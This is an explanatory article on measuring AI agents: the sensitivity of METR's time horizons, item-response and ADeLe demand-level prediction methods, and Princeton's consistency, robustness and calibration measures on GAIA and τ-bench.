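Analysts can get quite different horizons from the same runs of the same tasks, depending on their modelling choices. In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on the size of this effect, prompted by the fitting mistake, whose correction had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry used Claude Opus 4.6 for most of the examples. It had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and so was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

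When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. A logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

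The choice of tasks matters more. METR has made about 15% of the suite public, and when Barry left those tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research problems. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, had raised a similar worry about the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most that year. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Barry's results suggest that such training had little effect on most models, whose horizons changed by only 5–10% without the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of them. The sample was still small enough that removing a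 few tasks could lower a model's horizon by hours.

The human times are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures for them. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though Barry is very unsure of the size of the effect.

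Estimates of human time can also be too low, because the calculation leaves out people who fail a task, and they might have needed much longer to finish it. The LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

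The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

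### Are all minutes equal?

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

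Here α is an AI system's ability, β is a slope that all the systems share, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's model, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve, as long as longer tasks never became easier. In a second version, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

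To check that the bend wasn't a quirk of the data, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both of their models beat a version of METR's model with a common slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. The measures overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, and for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be sure of. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the models gave almost the same curves, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part.

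Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their own model's ability scores, which they had not converted into time, to fit METR's chart. The scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be mainly a score for overall ability on the suite, expressed in minutes. This would not undermine the ranking of the systems or the fact that they are improving quickly, but it would mean that a buyer should be careful about taking "four hours" literally.

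Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond 30 hours, where their data end. Difficulty might rise steeply, or it might level off again, in which case agents could advance from week-long to month-long tasks with little real improvement. METR's usual model could not detect either change because it has the straight line built in.

### Work that is unlike the tests

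A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compared results from several existing benchmarks, horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. The absolute figures are now out of date, but computer use still follows a different pattern. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in ordinary computer programs, 76.3% of the tasks that took a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that took less than half an hour. An agent that reconciles invoices by clicking through an accounting program may struggle with steps that a person finds trivial.

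The people METR times also have no prior knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. The company's bookkeeper may reconcile a month of invoices in two hours because they know which supplier always bills late and which one rounds its tax. A newcomer might need a whole day, and that is the time to compare with an agent's horizon. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. Similarly, matching three hundred unrelated invoices is mostly a short task repeated, but tracing one discrepancy through a year of accounts may be a long task.

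Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. For example, a reconciliation with correct totals can be of little use if nobody can follow how the agent reached them.

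Measured time horizons can also understate what agents can do on very tidy work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee wrote that agents had built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Both projects have unusually exact specifications, and an agent can test its progress as it works.

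*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of agents at work to test whether a second property of tasks, such as tidiness or ease of checking, explains differences in agents' performance that human time does not. It found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested. Its author attributes this mostly to limits in the data and method, but also came away more inclined to think that no simple, measurable property of tasks explains where agents are strong.

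## Statistical models that predict success on new tasks

One way to measure a task's difficulty is by how long it takes a person. Examination boards have long used another, which doesn't require timing. They infer how hard a question is from who answers it correctly, and how able a student is from which questions the student gets right. The standard method for estimating both at once is item response theory, in which an "item" is a single question or task.

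### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. If a test-taker has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The predicted chance of success depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. It is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1, 50% if the two are equal, and 27% if ability falls short by 1. METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task.

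Testers can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate both from a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a pass or failure in each cell. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table, even if some cells are empty. Once a system has attempted a few dozen items, the formula predicts its results on the others, and some researchers use these predictions to shorten expensive benchmarks.

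Fuller versions add two more numbers for each item: a slope, which describes how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and a floor, which allows for lucky guesses. On a question with four options the floor is 25%, so a test-taker whose ability is 1 below the question's difficulty has a chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%, of answering correctly.

An ability estimated in this way differs from a success rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluation, points out that average accuracy is a score a system achieved, while θ exists only within a particular statistical model, and that confusing the two leads to misreadings. For example, two agents that each complete 60 of 100 tasks can get different ability estimates if the tasks have different slopes, because success counts for more on a task that sharply separates stronger from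 weaker agents.

The basic model also can't estimate a task's difficulty, b, until several systems have attempted it, so the bookkeeper can't use it to predict whether a system will process next month's invoices correctly.

### One scale for many benchmarks

In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI used the same mathematics to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the index relies on overlap between the sets of benchmarks used for different models.

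Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A's ability is then one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. This puts B two units above the easy benchmark, where the formula predicts it would score 88%. A chain of such overlaps can place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale. The scale's published numbers are a convention, like degrees Celsius, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

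A single ability score implies the same ranking of test-takers on every benchmark, but real rankings often vary. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Models also differ from one another in more than general ability. Epoch found a second pattern in their scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models.

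An extension from August 2026 therefore uses four abilities for each test-taker. Each benchmark has four weights, which reflect how much each ability counts towards its score, and the weighted sum of the abilities replaces θ in the formula. The developers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. The extension predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single number did.

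The axes are less certain than their names suggest. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the program produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the developers added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis than the other six did.

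### When the test-takers define the difficulty

Voudouris and colleagues' objection to inferring difficulty only from failures applies to Epoch's index as well as to item response theory. Suppose ten agents that can't process images all fail the tasks with photographed receipts but handle currency conversion well. The receipt tasks would be rated hard and the conversion tasks easy. Ten newer agents that read images well but make arithmetic mistakes would reverse the order, even though the tasks are the same. The ability estimates would shift too, because they are on the same scale as the difficulty estimates.

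Systems plainly differ in several ways, so the gaps between item difficulties can depend on which systems took the test. If one ability accounted for all the differences between systems, those gaps would be the same, apart from chance, whichever systems were tested.

The ADeLe Team (2026), which developed a rival method, argues that testers of people can accept this because the structure of human abilities has stayed much the same for generations, whereas AI systems change every few months. In 2023, one analysis of language models' scores found three underlying abilities, and another a few months later found only one. The ADeLe Team attributes this difference to the changing mix of systems and the narrow choice of benchmarks. It also notes that a skill that every system has, or that none has, causes no differences in scores, so the statistics can't reveal it. If all the agents in the table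 could open a spreadsheet, the analysis would not show that a job requires that skill.

The alternative is to describe what a task requires before looking at who passes it. Psychologists partly did this in the 1970s with the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty from a list of its features, so it can predict the difficulty of a new item. But it describes each person with a single ability score, and it still needs responses from a group of test-takers to estimate each feature's weight.

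A closer forerunner is the Bayesian triangulation of Burden and colleagues (2023). They specified which abilities each task needed and how much of each, then used a system's passes and failures to infer the range of abilities that could plausibly have produced them. For instance, a system that reaches nearby objects but not distant ones in equally complex mazes probably has weak vision rather than poor navigation. The method was laborious because experts had to build a model of the abilities involved and rate the tasks by hand.

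### Eighteen rubrics

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a language model to rate the demands of tasks. Their method, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), has 18 rubrics. Each rubric defines one kind of demand and describes its levels from 0 (none) to 5+, with three example questions for each level.

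Eleven of the rubrics cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, picking out relevant information, knowing the limits of one's knowledge and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, including one for applied fields such as business, law and medicine. The remaining two are atypicality and volume, which can make a question harder without requiring deeper thought.

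In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a well-known psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are supposed to have a meaning that doesn't depend on any AI system. Roughly, a question is at level L if a group of 10^L people would have a 95% chance of including at least one who could answer it. This means about 26% of people could answer a level 1 question, 3% a level 2 question and 0.3% a level 3 question.

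Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o give 18 ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people scored a sample and then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters see each other's answers and reconsider their own. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92.

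Some of GPT-4o's ratings were still far off. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human raters gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4, presumably because it counted biology that belonged under natural sciences.

### Familiar, long and guessable questions

Atypicality, volume and a nineteenth measure, unguessability, are meant to capture reasons for success or failure that have little to do with the ability a benchmark is named after.

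Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or something close to it, has already appeared on the internet or in a textbook. A model may have memorized the answer to a common question. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so it resembles METR's measure of task length. It accounts for questions that are hard only because they have many easy parts, such as ten simple additions that must all be right. Unguessability is the percentage chance of guessing wrong, so a question with four options scores 75.

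A program using only these three measures could predict a model's successes and failures on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.742, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all 19 measures, the AUROC was 0.838. Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty of existing benchmarks comes from features they were not meant to test. That may be too strong, because questions with high volume or atypicality also tend to require more reasoning, so these measures partly reflect what the others measure. When the researchers removed all three from the full set, the AUROC fell only to 0.827.

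### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues run the model on all the questions and sort the questions by level on that scale. They leave out any question with a higher level on another scale, since the model might fail it for a different reason. Then they plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the area under the curve, which normally equals the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

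In the preprint's example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. As with a 50% time horizon, the model fails some questions below level 4.3. Its average accuracy on the 3,785 questions was 62%. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% without changing the ability score.

Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable. Few of the questions were very difficult, so the fitted curves for the best models reach 50% beyond the data, and the location of that point depends partly on the researchers' assumption that success drops to zero by level 20.

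Zhou and colleagues compared the ability profiles, made up of the 18 abilities, of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to write out their reasoning were better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at understanding minds, though only about 300 questions tested understanding minds.

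### A task that needs the wrong thing

The preprint illustrates prediction with a system that has four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task with four demands, (0, 4, 1, 0). The system's total ability is 9 and the total demand is 5, so a comparison of averages would suggest success. Taking the scales one at a time gives a different answer:

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance on this scale alone |
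|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The last column uses the Rasch formula. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low and its surplus on the third is no help. The comparison also suggests raising the second ability or changing the task so that it needs less of it. If the second scale were knowledge of tax law, for example, the user could supply the relevant rules.

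How to combine the four chances is less obvious. If the task needs all four abilities and they fail independently, the overall chance is their product, about 7%. Zhou and colleagues instead tested formulas that average the chances. One uses the geometric mean, which for these four numbers is 52%, making success slightly more likely than failure. Across the real questions, that formula ranked successes above failures fairly well (AUROC 0.738), but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. So for serious prediction they trained a program to learn the combination from data.

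### How well the predictions work

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees to produce a probability. Its inputs were a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They tested it on new questions from tasks used in training, then on tasks excluded from training, and finally on entire benchmarks excluded from training.

They compared it with several alternatives. One was a random forest that saw only a single rating, GPT-4o's answer when asked how difficult the question was from 1 to 5. Two others worked from the text of the question: a Llama model with extra training for the purpose, and a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

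| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Question text, trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The first two rows come from the *Nature* version. The last two come from the preprint, whose figures for demand levels are almost identical.

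On familiar tasks, predictions from demand levels were only as good as those from the trained Llama model, though training took four seconds instead of 300 hours. On unfamiliar tasks, they were better. The programs that read the text had probably learned quirks of wording that helped only within a benchmark, and the one with word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The demand-based probabilities stayed close to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average.

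The 19 measures outperformed a single difficulty rating by 0.109 on familiar tasks but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks, which are closest to a buyer's situation. The lead was smaller still for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the preprint reports 0.710 on new benchmarks, against 0.672 for the single rating. For two of the DeepSeek models, the single rating did slightly better. Asking a language model "how hard is this?" may therefore provide much of the predictive value, although the rating can't explain why a task is hard.

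The researchers attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks to gaps in their data, since the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain too few very hard questions. That is plausible, but testing it would require a larger set of questions. They also found that six of the measures, scoring 0.742, did almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks, though the best six differed between model families.

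Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy of predictions on new tasks as about 88%. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's success on new questions from familiar tasks. The AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85, and neither figure is an accuracy. Because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicted success for o1 would be 84% accurate, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for deciding which answers to check.

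### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

The same ratings can describe a benchmark. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to test with the abilities they test according to the ratings, and gave each benchmark a validity score. The score seems to be the number of abilities in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The science benchmark SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero, including one named "Reasoning".

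To count as testing an ability, a benchmark needs questions that require different levels of it. A benchmark that doesn't meet this standard can still provide some information. If every question requires the same moderate amount of reasoning, for example, a model without that ability will fail, but the scores can't show how much reasoning other models are capable of.

Demand levels are more persuasive as an explanation of contradictory headlines. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored near the maximum on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but 61.8% on the easier half of the competition benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the harder half. Someone could cite these results as proof either that language models reason or that they don't. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K's reasoning demands are low, that OlymMATH's easier problems are mostly around level 3, and that many more of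 its harder ones are at level 4. The model's ability lies between those two levels, where a small rise in demand causes a large fall in success.

Zhou and colleagues apply a similar argument to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely discussed paper in which models solved small puzzles but collapsed on larger versions. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 255 with eight. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the three-disc puzzle 93% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time. They therefore attribute the collapse mainly to volume. Whether the collapse still shows a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined, because keeping 255 steps straight could itself count as part of it.

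### How much of the circle remains

Rating the demands of tasks avoids the central problem that Voudouris and colleagues describe, because each system's abilities are estimated from its own results alone. Adding a hundred new systems would leave GPT-4o's profile unchanged. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain that this approach has become practical because language models can apply rubrics cheaply and an AI system can answer thousands of questions, which few people would do.

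The profile still depends on the choice of questions, though less than an average does. Most questions make several demands at once, and leaving out questions that rate higher on another demand doesn't fully separate the demands. A question at level 4 for logic may also be at level 4 for mathematics, so it would not be left out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a different mixture of questions could change the curves.

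The scale is also still defined in terms of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes this explicit by converting rubric ratings into the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. Humanity is a much steadier reference group than this year's language models, but anything nearly everyone can do gets a rating near zero, even if it is hard for machines. Clicking the right button in an accounting program is probably an example, since agents fail many short computer tasks.

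A language model might also rate questions as hard because it would fail them itself, which would reintroduce the circularity. The evidence is mostly reassuring. GPT-4o was the most predictable model even when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, and GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters had almost no overall correlation with its own failures (−0.06). On individual scales the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but each of these figures comes from a small sample.

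Some puzzles don't need raters to judge their difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) estimates difficulty from the items themselves using Kt, which combines the length of a program that produces the answer with the time the program needs. This is about as objective as a measure of difficulty can be, but nobody knows how to calculate Kt for a task like resolving a disputed delivery.

Most of the evidence for ADeLe comes from its developers. In an essay, the ADeLe Team urges other researchers to adopt the method. A co-author of the ADeLe paper wrote *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a favourable account on the Effective Altruism Forum, and warns there of being "likely somewhat biased". The held-out benchmarks are a serious test, but the same group chose the benchmarks, wrote the rubrics and trained the predictors. A trial by people with no stake in the method, on questions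 the developers had never seen, would be stronger evidence than another internal comparison.

### From questions to jobs

ADeLe's results come from text questions that a model answers in a single reply. According to the preprint, few of these questions test agent-like behaviour such as adapting to a changing situation. The ADeLe Team also acknowledge that the first version predates today's much stronger models and agents. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a current model would probably fail too few to measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would extend the scales without changing old scores.

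Harder questions would not be enough for agents. A text question normally contains everything a rater needs to judge it, but the difficulty of "reconcile last month's invoices" depends on the files involved. A rater who sees only the request can't know that one invoice is in yen or that an addendum changes how to treat the legal fees. To rate the job properly, the rater would have to examine the files and perhaps do much of the work.

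Tools complicate the comparison between a task's demands and an agent's abilities. A model without tools needs careful arithmetic to add up three hundred amounts, but an agent can write a short program to do it. The simplest solution is to keep the demand rating as it is and measure the ability profile of the whole agent, including its harness. Evaluators would then have to repeat the tests after each change to the agent, but they could use a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same profiles as the full set.

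Predicting agents' success may also require scales that the 18 rubrics lack, such as scales for recovering from a mistake, keeping track of a plan for hours or noticing that a file has changed. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to tendencies such as ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Including this habit changed predictions on benchmarks where the accompanying text didn't answer half the questions, but not on benchmarks where the habit was irrelevant. It could also matter when an agent is doing bookkeeping and a receipt is missing.

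The four-axis index includes results from real agent benchmarks, such as repairing software and completing freelance projects, but it cannot place a new job on its scales until several systems have tried it. ADeLe can rate a new job in advance, but its predictions have so far been checked only on questions. To combine the two approaches, researchers could rate a varied set of agent jobs, including their files, before running any agents on them, and then test whether the ratings predict which jobs fail. Even an AUROC of 0.75, the figure for new benchmarks, would help the bookkeeper decide which reconciliations to check first, because the predictions would rank a job that fails as riskier than one that succeeds about three times out of four.

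## Experiments that repeat a task, reword it or disturb its surroundings

An agent that succeeds on half its jobs may complete the same half every time, or it may have an even chance on every job each time it runs. A bookkeeper can learn which jobs to give the first kind of agent, but somebody has to check all the second kind's results. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish them, because both score about 50%. Researchers therefore repeat tasks under identical conditions. They also reword the instructions or make tools fail, because a dependable agent should cope with changes that leave the job the same.

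### Two agents that both average 50%

Suppose a test has three bookkeeping tasks. Agent A's probabilities of completing them are 1, 0.5 and 0. Agent B has a probability of 0.5 of completing each one.

Two common measures describe what happens over k attempts at the same task. If p is the probability of success on a task and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

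pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. Another measure, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)². A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0. With three attempts at each task, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
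| pass@3 | (1 + 0.875 + 0) / 3 = 62.5% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | (1 + 0.125 + 0) / 3 = 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Outcome consistency | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 | 0 |

Which agent is better depends on whether someone can easily tell when a result is correct. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake can run agent B until it passes, so pass@k is the relevant figure. A bookkeeper whose agent posts straight to the ledger needs a high pass^k. As the number of attempts grows, B's pass@k approaches 100% and its pass^k approaches zero, while A's figures settle at 67% and 33%.

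Benchek and colleagues report the share of bookkeeping tasks solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) and the share solved in all eight (pass^8). Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, though METR's runs look more like A because many tasks were always passed and many were never passed.

### Twelve measures borrowed from safety engineering

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University combined repetition, rewording and tool faults in one study of 15 models. They started from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because the field has not settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or what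 conditions it will run in. A feature list is impossible for much the same reason.

They chose instead to measure four kinds of behaviour that safety standards in several industries care about. Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness means still succeeding when conditions get worse. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that failures are rare and do limited damage. The four dimensions contain twelve measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

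| Dimension | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes of repeated runs | Average of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of successes |
| | The mix of actions, and their order (two measures) | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Cost, time and other resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions (three measures) | Accuracy when disturbed ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
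| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations |

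The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model was tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for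 τ-bench gives examples of these errors, including answer keys that required cancellations the airline's policy forbids.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions. For the models that allow it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in how the model picks its next piece of text. The runs still varied, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the computers that run the models.

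For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In another test, software interrupted tool calls with a probability of 0.2, imitating timeouts, server errors and similar faults. Another test changed the names and formats of data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

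### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy rose steeply over 24 months of releases while reliability improved only a little. Their dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, breaks down the results by agent. These τ-bench figures come from its pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

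| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

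The gap is wider on GAIA, where the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 79.2% but their overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on this benchmark.

These gains may look small partly because the scale limits them. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, and robustness makes up a third of the overall score, so that third had almost no room to rise.

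The Brier score causes the opposite problem because it depends heavily on accuracy. It accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every task would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 79.5%, its overall reliability would rise by about 0.20, compared with the actual rise of 0.18, even if it got no better at detecting its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one is not, so the small gains they report may partly reflect better accuracy.

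An agent that always fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent on GAIA, with 12.9% of answers correct, scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the best. The researchers say that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models' consistency is probably also partly due to failing the same tasks every time. In the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores.

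Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. On GAIA, Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 3.5 Flash consistency scores of 0.82 for its mix of actions and 0.61 for their order. It scored 0.69 for resource use, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 37% of the average. A bookkeeper who pays for the resources used in each run could therefore get noticeably different bills for the same task.

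### Broken tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues report that agents handle technical faults well but are more sensitive to changes in wording. On GAIA, ten of the 15 agents scored 1.00 for tool faults, and the average was 0.97. For rewordings, the average was 0.82, and scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly. Its rewording score of 0.77 implies that it answered about 53% of the reworded questions correctly.

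Rewording tasks generally did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same result. On GAIA, the same small difference can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on what that search returns.

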